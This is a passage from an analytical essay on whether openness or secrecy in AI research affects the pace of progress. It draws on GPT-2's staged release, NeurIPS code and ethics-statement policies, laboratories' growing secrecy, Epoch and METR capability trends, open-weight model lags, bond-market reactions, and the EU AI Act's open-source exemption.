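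A delayed release can end much sooner than planned if the weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked them after 12 days.

The four to seven months measure diffusion, and neither Solaiman and colleagues nor Shevlane tried to measure whether AI advanced more slowly as a result. There are reasons to think any effect was small. The paper explained the method from the start, and Leahy said the code OpenAI released was "basically 80% of what you need". NVIDIA trained its much larger model within six months of the announcement, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion parameters in early 2020.

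The delay did waste some effort. Leahy used about $43,000 worth of computing, so he and the Brown students together used more than half a million dollars' worth to rebuild a model that already existed. Researchers without access to the largest version also had to postpone any work that depended on it, such as testing whether people could detect its writing. But Leahy said the mystery around GPT-2 was part of what attracted him, so withholding the model may have drawn new people into the field, though nobody has added up these gains and losses.

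### Asking authors to share their code

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is the leading conference in machine learning. In 2019 its organisers began to "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that reported experiments with a new algorithm. Authors could wait until the final version of the paper to provide it.

Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that fewer than half of the accepted papers came with code in 2018, and 74.4% did in 2019. The share rose by more than 24 percentage points even though there was no penalty for withholding code.

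The policy may not be the only reason authors shared their code. ICML, another large conference, told authors in 2019 that it "highly" encouraged code and would consider it when choosing papers, and 67% of its final papers had code. But ICML was also applying pressure, so without figures from a similar conference that made no request, we can't tell how many authors would have shared their code anyway.

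Some of the code that authors reported sharing may also have been missing. About 40% of authors said they had provided code when they first submitted to NeurIPS, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those submissions, or about 29% of the total. Some reviewers may not have looked, and Pineau and colleagues don't report a similar check for the final versions.

Companies had worried that the policy would expose proprietary software. Authors from industry often left out the code at first and added it after the conference had accepted the paper. By then, most of them said they had shared it. A company could still keep a valuable method secret by not writing a paper about it, just as inventors who feared early publication could avoid the American patent law of 1999 by not applying for a patent.

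In Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, fewer people took part when everyone could read their code. Submissions to NeurIPS, however, rose 39%, from 4,856 in 2018 to 6,743 in 2019. The field was growing quickly, so the conference's code policy could still have put off a few authors. But academic authors had little to lose from the policy, because they had to provide their code only after they had secured credit for the paper.

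Some evidence suggests that shared code makes research more productive. Pineau and colleagues cite a study that tried to reproduce the results of 255 machine learning papers from their text. It succeeded for 63.5% of the papers overall, 85% when the original authors helped, and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, the result fits Krakovna's point that a paper alone is often not enough, and code can supply part of what is missing.

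Reviewers made only moderate use of the code. They reported that it was available in 5,298 cases, that they looked at it in 2,255, and that they found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, they wished they had code. But reviewers have little time for each paper, and someone who wants to build on a method has much more reason to read its code.

Pineau and colleagues did not measure whether the extra code sped up research, and they list its effect on follow-up work among the questions that still need careful study. A researcher would have to compare later work that builds on similar papers with and without code, as economists did with Bell's patents and Celera's genes. The researcher would also have to account for the possibility that people who share code write better papers to begin with.

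These figures are also seven years old, and they cover conference papers rather than the most advanced commercial models. Computing power is again the limit for the largest training runs. Pineau and colleagues point out that other groups reproduced the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Google's language model BERT within months or even weeks, but those groups must have had a great deal of computing power.

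### Asking authors about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and its possible consequences for society, "both positive and negative". The conference also set up an ethics review. Reviewers could flag a paper, and specialists would advise on whether to accept it. The organisers said they would not reject a paper just because of its statement, but they could reject it on ethical grounds.

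In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Around 10% of authors effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable", as the rules allowed for theoretical work. The share was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. By far the longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2.

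Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Words similar to "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement, and words similar to "negative" 3.6 times. Counting words is a crude measure of attitudes, but Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos found a similar tendency when they read 300 statements closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Some authors listed only benefits. Others wrote that the consequences were hard to discuss because they would depend on how people used the work. A few described specific harms in detail.

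Very little research stayed unpublished as a result. Thirteen papers went through ethics review in 2020, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds, but their authors could still post them online. The true effect could be larger, because nobody recorded how many researchers dropped a project or left out a dangerous detail before submitting. However, neither study of the statements reports such a case.

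The reviews in 2021 show why caution rarely led to secrecy. One paper described how to recognise individual chess players from their moves, and the reviewers worried that similar methods could identify people in other ways, such as from their writing. The authors added a section on ethics, and the conference accepted the paper with the method still included. Shevlane concludes that the process affected how researchers wrote about risk much more than what they released. Its organisers saw it mainly as a way to educate authors.

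Sometimes the pressure led authors to say less about risk. A paper submitted to another conference, ICLR, in 2022 warned in its ethics statement that advanced AI might escape human control. A reviewer asked the authors to be more specific about their own work. They deleted the warning and wrote that they could not foresee any negative social impact.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. Its new organisers had surveyed authors, who wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. In 2021 the organisers introduced a checklist that covered matters such as reproducibility and asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative impacts. They still expected a discussion of harm, but let authors decide where to put it.

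The statements probably took little research time. In a small survey that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, most of the 50 researchers had spent less than two hours on theirs. At two hours for each of the 1,898 accepted papers, the total would be about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of work for one person. No one has measured whether the requirement changed the pace of research, but so few papers were withheld that there was little reason to expect it would.

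Shevlane thinks a conference is a poor place to control dangerous technology. Most papers make small improvements to general methods, and any harm comes years later from many such improvements combined. To slow down a line of research, an organiser would have to reject hundreds of papers that each looked harmless.

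## AI laboratories that closed by choice while progress sped up

Conferences can ask authors for their code, but laboratories decide how much to reveal about their best models. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have become more secretive, though no law or professional norm required it. AI progress sped up over the same years. This doesn't show that secrecy helped, because computing power, spending and AI's own contribution to research were also growing, or that it was harmless, because many ideas became known outside the closed laboratories within months.

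### How three laboratories closed

When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world. According to Björkegren (2026), *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, it released the weights and code of its first language model, GPT-1, delayed releasing the full GPT-2, and kept the weights of later models private. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 went further, giving the model's test results but leaving out its size, hardware, training data, training method and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). OpenAI cited safety and competition as reasons.

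Some observers noted that developers became secretive just as their models became commercially valuable. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that developers prefer to close their models as the models improve. If they are right, progress caused some of the secrecy, and secrecy and progress would increase together even if secrecy did nothing to speed up progress.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper that the company wanted to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers the company considered strategic had to wait six months, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the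 Transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and its design became the basis of OpenAI's GPT models.

DeepMind also held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Hiding an unflattering test result probably slows other researchers less than hiding a training method. All these accounts rely on the same newspaper's anonymous sources.

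Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, predicted that the restrictions would hold back innovation. For example, she doubted that DeepMind would release AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules. But AlphaFold mostly helps biologists, so withholding a system like it would slow progress in medicine more than progress in AI.

Meta was the most open of the three before it changed course. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone leaked them to the public. Meta tried to have the copies removed, but that July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models, arguing among other things that outsiders would help improve Meta's own.

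By 2026 Meta was backing away from this, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In April it released its next major model, Muse Spark, which outsiders could use only through Meta's own service. In August it also released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, as the *Hindustan Times* reported. Meta now shares the weights of some models but not others, much as OpenAI does.

### A transparency score that fell

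Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on whether they disclose 100 items of information, such as where their training data came from and how much energy they used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

Changes in method account for some of this movement. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 items. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the items and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

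The companies' own behaviour is better evidence that openness fell. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to send a report dropped from 74% to 30%, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI had the top two scores in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

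The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a mild outside pressure for openness. It seems to have worked in 2024, when companies disclosed information because they were asked, but many declined to answer a year later. Wan and colleagues think the large differences between companies mostly reflect how much each one cares about transparency, rather than any pressure they share.

Companies that release open-weight models can still score low on transparency. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were all scored for such models and averaged only 30 on the index. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies revealed least about, and information on both would help a rival build the next model. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes how some information now goes to selected recipients instead of the public. This may help a regulator,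 but researchers who don't receive the information can't build on it.

### How Epoch measures the pace

Epoch AI, a research organisation, fits a statistical model to the results of many benchmark tests to produce one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. A model earns a higher score mainly by doing well on tests where other models do poorly. The first version of GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 about 158.

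Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, gives the rates as about 8 points a year before and about 15 after. The figures start in December 2021, and Epoch warns that those from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less reliable. A point on the index has no fixed practical value, so a 90% faster rise doesn't mean that AI became useful 90% faster.

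Other measures support the finding. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs to do them. Progress on that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined.

The timing gives little support to the idea that secrecy caused the speed-up. OpenAI published its uninformative GPT-4 report 13 months before the speed-up began, the news about DeepMind came a year after, and Meta released Muse Spark two years after. The average transparency score peaked in May 2024, one month after the speed-up began, so the dates alone could just as easily suggest that openness made AI advance faster.

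A more likely cause is the reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. On the three measures that sped up, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best.

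The prospect of keeping its method secret may still have led OpenAI to spend more on reasoning, as Schumpeter's argument would suggest. Any advantage from secrecy was brief, though, because rivals had their own reasoning models within months.

### Computing power, money and AI assistance

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. American companies are building data centres on a larger scale than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. AI laboratories use most of their computing for experiments, so more chips mean more research as well as larger models.

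Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress should benefit the most from shared ideas, but it is hard to measure. Estimates range from about a threefold gain in efficiency each year to far more, with wide margins of error, so a modest loss from secrecy could easily go undetected.

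In the accounting model, growing effort could easily hide such a loss. With λ = 0.5, a 90% rise in pace takes 3.6 times the effort if productivity stays the same, and about 4.8 times if secrecy lowers productivity by 13%, as in the earlier examples. If effort grew as fast as chip sales, developers would reach the first figure in about 17 months and the second in about 20. An observer would need to know the growth of research effort very accurately to tell the two cases apart.

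AI now also helps to build its successors. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Globaia, a website that summarises the findings, reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. A laboratory gets this help whether or not it publishes, so its progress can speed up even if other laboratories' secrecy deprives it of useful ideas.

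### How ideas get out

A company can keep a method out of its papers, but the people who know it can talk to friends or change jobs. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, for example. Epoch AI points out that researchers also move to the leading laboratories, and that the richest laboratories can pay the most. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The leaders may therefore gain as many ideas from staff moves as they lose.

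Rivals can also work out a method for themselves once they know it is possible. Although DeepMind had made little information public, a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute. A company that sells a new kind of model gives its rivals a much clearer hint than Flerov had in 1942, when he had to guess from missing journal papers that a bomb was possible.

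Anyone who can use a closed model can collect its answers and train another model on them, which developers loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the skill of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to other models.

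Distillation works less well when the new model is small. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen trained on R1's answers scored 62% with 32 billion parameters and 34% with 1.5 billion. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar performance with several times less computing power. Because distillation helps developers catch up, it mostly counts as diffusion. A laboratory can prevent it by keeping its best model for itself or a few chosen customers.

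Open releases give closed laboratories ideas they can use. DeepSeek has published a way to save memory when running a model and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, both of which anyone can adopt. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied a Reddit forum where people who run open models on their own computers shared datasets, tests and software for running models. The study did not measure whether these contributions improved the best models, but closed developers are free to use them.

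A laboratory that closes while others stay open can therefore keep learning from them. Szilard made the same point in 1939 about the physicists who refused to join him in keeping results secret. If every laboratory closed, none could learn from the others this way, so the success of a few secretive companies is weak evidence of what would happen under a rule that stopped everyone from publishing.

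These leaks don't replace research. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined, and Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a rival that learned a method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy other laboratories' results.

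### Open-weight models a few months behind

Open-weight models have fallen only slightly further behind closed models, though one might expect the gap to keep widening if closed laboratories were keeping their ideas to themselves. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. From January to May 2026 the average was four months, or 8 points on the index.

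Epoch calculates this lag by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, it repeats the comparison many times with resampled test results and counts the open model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of them. That standard is generous, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points would take about seven months to close, which is closer to the six-month figure.

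Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis that compares the two kinds of test, suggests that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Some of that difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

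The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives figures for computer security and for reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different general index, from the company Artificial Analysis.

| What the test covers | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch's usual standard | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
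| General capability, Epoch's stricter standard | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| General capability, Artificial Analysis index (one model) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Computer security | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

One explanation for a lag this short is that closed laboratories make the discoveries, the ideas leak out, and open developers copy them a few months later. If so, the laboratories' formal closure has made them only a little less open in practice, and the speed-up since 2024 is weak evidence about how real secrecy would affect progress.

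The other explanation is parallel invention. Every developer can see roughly what to try next, and those with enough computing power make the same discoveries at about the same time, whatever the others publish. In that case, secrecy makes developers repeat each other's work but doesn't delay the discoveries by much.

The history fits both explanations. It took more than a year for an open model, Meta's largest Llama 3, to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*. But DeepSeek released R1 only four months after the first version of o1. If training takes about three months, that left around a month to work out the method, so DeepSeek had probably already started or needed little more than the news that it could be done. Epoch notes that most major inventions came from the companies with the most computing power. This would happen if everyone else copies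 them, but also if everyone works independently and the companies with the most computing power usually finish first.

The lag partly reflects which companies choose to publish their weights. In Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro, a leading closed model, scores about 159, Meta's unpublished Muse Spark about 155, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 about 152. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap between open and closed models in spring 2026 could have been about half as wide, even if ideas spread no faster. A single release can also change the gap quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

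None of these figures measures how fast the leading models are improving. Open and closed models could stay four months apart whether both were improving quickly or slowly.

### What bond traders made of open and closed releases

Björkegren used financial markets instead of benchmark scores to look for the effect of openness. In economic theory, if people expect to be much richer in 30 years, they have less reason to save now, so long-term interest rates should rise. Rates should also rise if people expect a catastrophe that would make their savings worthless. Long-term bond yields might therefore reflect what investors think AI will do.

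In an earlier study, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on US government bonds fell around the release of major models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added open-weight models, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. For each trading day from 15 days before a release to 15 days after it, he estimated how far yields moved beyond their usual trend, then added up the daily movements. He estimated the movements around open and closed releases together because many of the 31-day periods overlapped.

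The table shows the changes in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

| 30-year US government bonds | After a closed release | After an open release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| Protected against inflation | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the two movements roughly cancelled out. He also sorted the models by performance, by distance from the best model of the day and, for open models, by whether the developer was Chinese. Whether the weights were open explained the pattern better than any of these. The difference between open and closed releases was clearer than the rise after open releases, which he could not distinguish from the normal trend in some tests.

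Taken at face value, the result means that investors expect either more growth or more danger from open models than from closed ones. Björkegren also offers other explanations. Many kinds of firm can adapt an open model and run it on their own computers, and they may borrow to do so, which would push up interest rates. The increase would then reflect expectations that AI will be more widely used, not that progress at the frontier will speed up. The smaller movements in inflation-protected bonds suggest that expected inflation explains part of the effect.

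On the forecasting website Metaculus, people predict when the first general AI system will appear. Björkegren also found that these predictions moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases. If openness itself made people expect faster progress, the predicted dates should have moved differently around the two kinds of release.

The study also has weak evidence on incentives. In 2023 and 2024, the shares of American technology companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google did worse around open releases than around closed ones. This fits Saint-Paul's first model, in which free AI models reduce the profits of companies that sell AI. However, many of these differences were not statistically significant, and for some companies they disappeared or reversed when Björkegren included 2025.

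The main limitation is that the method works only if release dates are unrelated to whatever else was moving the bond market. With 47 releases in under three years, a few coincidences could change the results a lot. Developers also chose for themselves whether to publish the weights in every case, so the study can't show how investors would react to a rule about publication.

### Data that would separate the causes

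The most useful records would show when each laboratory first got each important method to work, and whether its researchers had learned of it from a paper, a new colleague, a rival's product or their own experiments. Such records would distinguish copying from parallel invention and show how much work the laboratories had repeated.

DeepMind's six-month embargo could serve as a natural experiment. DeepMind's reviewers must have found some papers hard to classify. An economist with access to their decisions could compare how much later work built on the borderline papers they judged strategic and on the borderline papers they let through. Gross made a similar comparison using wartime patents that had stayed secret for different lengths of time.

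Researchers could separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power by training models with methods from different years, using the same data and computing power. They would need to test several model sizes, because some methods, including the Transformer, save more computing in larger models. They would also need each laboratory's yearly research budget to see whether spending rose faster after the laboratory stopped publishing.

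Secrecy makes all of this harder, because training compute is among the things companies now disclose least. But METR's work at Anthropic shows that a laboratory can let outsiders study its progress without publishing its methods. The same arrangement could cover discovery dates and budgets.

Even complete records would cover only laboratories that closed by choice. A rule that applied to some developers and exempted similar ones would allow a fairer comparison.

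## The European Union's lighter rules for open models

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers from some paperwork if they publish a model's weights under a free enough licence, though it does not require anyone to publish them. The most powerful models do not qualify for the exemption, so the Act encourages openness least for the models whose openness would matter most to progress at the frontier.

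The rules cover *general-purpose AI models*, which can do a wide range of tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it would apply them in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a rough test, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train and can produce language, images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this amount of computation as typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large set of training data.

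### What an open licence saves

*Article 53*, the main provision as published online by the European Commission, lists four duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from two of them, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. These exemptions don't apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models or those with a comparable impact.

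| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
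| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

Developers have to publish only the summary of training data. The technical documentation describes how they trained the model, including the computing power and energy used. Developers give it to the authorities on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. The documentation that developers give other companies can leave out trade secrets. Rival researchers therefore learn little about a closed developer's methods as a result of the Act.

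The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that open developers must still provide the summary and the copyright policy because publishing a model's weights doesn't show what data went into it. However, they no longer have to document their training process for the authorities, so a developer can publish its weights, qualify for the exemption and keep its training method secret. This is a serious gap for Bostrom's question because other developers need the method to build the next model.

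### No exemption at the frontier

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which is 100 times the level at which the rules normally start to apply. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. In 2025 the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions, and said only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

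Above the line, an open developer has the same duties as a closed one and may find some of them harder to meet. A closed developer can watch how customers use its model and cut them off, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, and calls for them to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

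A developer could keep the exemption by training a slightly smaller model. This might hold back the best open models a little, though better methods would gradually make the limit less restrictive. If the computing power needed for the same performance falls by two-thirds each year, after two years developers could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about a ninth as much. The exemption would then cover more capable models than it does now, unless the Commission lowered the threshold or classified them individually.

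### What counts as open, and who can still make money

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) summarises the licence conditions in the guidelines. Anyone must be able to obtain the model for free, use it for any purpose, modify it and pass it on. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it makes companies pay once they have more than a certain number of users. The developer can still ban dangerous uses, as long as the ban is proportionate and doesn't discriminate.

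The developer may also ask for credit or require people to share copies on the same terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* adds that a licence still qualifies if it lets people sell modified versions as closed products. Such a licence makes an open model more useful to companies that want to adapt it for profit.

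Many open-weight models do not meet these conditions. Qiu and colleagues give Llama and Mistral Large as examples of models described as open source despite limits on commercial use. A developer that imposes limits like these would lose the exemption, even though anyone can download the weights.

Making money from the model can also end the exemption. *Recital 103* refers broadly to AI components that companies sell or "otherwise monetise", including through technical support. Read strictly, this could rule out many of the ways companies fund the software they give away. The guidelines are more lenient and allow a developer to sell support, extra tools or a more advanced version, as long as the basic model remains free and people don't have to buy anything to use it properly.

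For example, a company can publish its weights and charge customers who would rather not run the model themselves. But it loses the exemption if the model is available only on a paid or advertising-funded platform, if customers have to pay for essential security features, or if the model is free for academics but not for businesses.

Companies can still earn money from the complementary assets that Bostrom thought would keep research profitable under openness, such as a cloud company's data centres. But a laboratory without such assets gives up its most direct source of income, licensing the model to businesses. Opening the model would be worthwhile only if the laboratory saved a lot on documentation. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could take a stricter view of what counts as making money.

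The exemption requires developers to publish their weights, the model's architecture and instructions for using it, but not their training code or data. Singapore's proposed framework, which Qiu and colleagues also discuss, calls for open-source developers to release everything needed to retrain the model. That would help other researchers more, but the developer would give up more. The EU's exemption mostly encourages diffusion and follow-on work with finished models.

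A company that adapts someone else's model usually doesn't take on the duties of a general-purpose AI developer. It does so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then it normally has to document only its own changes. These rules also cover closed models, so they remove an obstacle to follow-on work without giving open models an advantage.

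### When a penalty makes opening up profitable

Qiu and colleagues use a theoretical model to show how a rule like this might change a developer's choice. The developer and the specialist firm that improves its AI model know the openness threshold and the penalty for staying below it before they agree how to divide the revenue from a closed model. The developer then decides how open to be.

For the AI Act, the penalty is best understood as the cost of the extra duties, since selling a closed model is legal. The developer's earnings are

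(εω + δ(1 − ω) − c(1 − ω)) × final performance − ω × starting performance − penalty

As before, ω is openness, δ the developer's share of closed revenue, ε its gain in reputation and c the running cost. The second term is the cost of releasing the model, which rises with openness and performance. The penalty applies only if ω is below the threshold.

In one of their settings, starting performance is 0.1, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.05. The regulator sets a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05.

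| | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | about 0 | 0.6 |
| Developer's share of closed revenue (δ) | 53% | 97% |
| Final performance | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Developer's earnings | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Specialist's earnings | 0.048 | 0.109 |

Both firms earn more under the rule, but they don't reach this result on their own. With a 53% share, the developer would earn only about 0.02 by opening its model to 0.6, less than half of what it earns by staying closed. The specialist could make openness worthwhile by offering a 97% share. But without a rule, the developer could accept that share, keep the model closed and earn 0.092, leaving the specialist with almost nothing.

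The penalty solves this trust problem. At a 97% share, the developer now earns 0.042 if it stays closed and 0.058 if it opens up, so the specialist can count on it to open up. The developer never pays the penalty, and the specialist improves the model far more than it would without the penalty.

At that share, any penalty above about 0.034 would be enough. Qiu and colleagues' general formula for the smallest penalty that works gives 0.195 here, more than five times as much. The formula assumes that final performance is the same whether the model is open or closed, although the specialist's improvements are the main benefit of opening it. A regulator who relied on it could set a much heavier penalty than necessary.

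### A stronger model and a weaker reason to improve it

Now suppose the starting performance is 1 instead of 0.1, with everything else unchanged. The developer would lose money by opening the model to 0.6, however the two firms divided the revenue, so it keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. The rule therefore makes the model no more open and no better. Because the firms bargain over what remains after the penalty, the specialist bears half the cost, and each firm earns about 0.45 instead of 0.475.

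A penalty above 0.95 would wipe out everything the developer could earn from the closed model, so the developer would withdraw, leaving the specialist with nothing to improve. For strong models, however, Qiu and colleagues find lower thresholds that a developer will meet if the penalty is large enough. The specialist then gains and improves the model more, but the developer earns less than it would without the rule.

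The theory treats starting performance as fixed, but the earnings formula gives some idea of how investment would change if the developer knew about the rule before building its model. In the weak-model example, with no rule and a 53% share, each extra unit of starting performance adds about 0.48 to the developer's earnings. Under the rule, at the new share, each extra unit adds about 0.43 in revenue after running costs but also 0.6 in release costs. A better starting model would therefore lower the developer's earnings, which would give it an incentive to spend less on research.

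This depends almost entirely on the assumed cost of release. Qiu and colleagues say this cost covers documentation and managing the safety risks of open models. But publishing an existing model's weights costs little, and the EU exemption reduces the documentation a developer has to write.

Without the release cost, the developer's gain from better starting performance would fall only from 0.48 to 0.43, or by about a tenth. But the rule would then be unnecessary in this example, because at the original 53% share the developer would earn about 0.08 by opening its model and 0.05 by keeping it closed. The assumed release cost therefore accounts for both the need for the rule and most of the harm to investment.

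The theory also leaves out rival developers. A company might meet the threshold because its competitors do, even if the penalty is small, or it might lose so much business to a free rival that it cuts its research. A single scale for openness doesn't fit the Act well either, since a model with public weights can miss the exemption because of one clause in its licence.

Qiu and colleagues use real models to test only their predictions about what developers do without a rule. In their data, Pythia is fully open and scores 893 in a ranking based on users' preferences, while Gemini has 92% of its components closed and scores 1,380. Gemini is also much newer, so the comparison mixes openness with several years of progress. In a second comparison, they count Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as closed, although its weights are public.

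For models with systemic risk, the Act gives open and closed developers the same duties, so it doesn't create even the small penalty in the example. If the theory is roughly right, the exemption could make some weaker models more open but would not change the leading laboratories' decisions. The extra work on weaker models could still produce ideas that the leading laboratories use.

### What developers have done so far

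The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would work with companies that had signed the Code of Practice and would not treat incomplete compliance as a breach. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and it can now also demand information and order companies to recall models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the Commission's updated copy marks no changes to the open-source exemption.

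Enforcement has therefore been possible for only about two months, which is too short to change research budgets much. But developers knew the rules were coming and could have reacted earlier, so their behaviour before August 2026 also matters.

Two companies known for open-weight models reacted differently to the Code of Practice. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*, 2025). Özcan and colleagues cite a report that Mistral had committed to the code. Neither decision changed what people could download, and a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's duties another way. Meta has since kept some of its best models closed, but its refusal to sign doesn't show that the Act was the reason.

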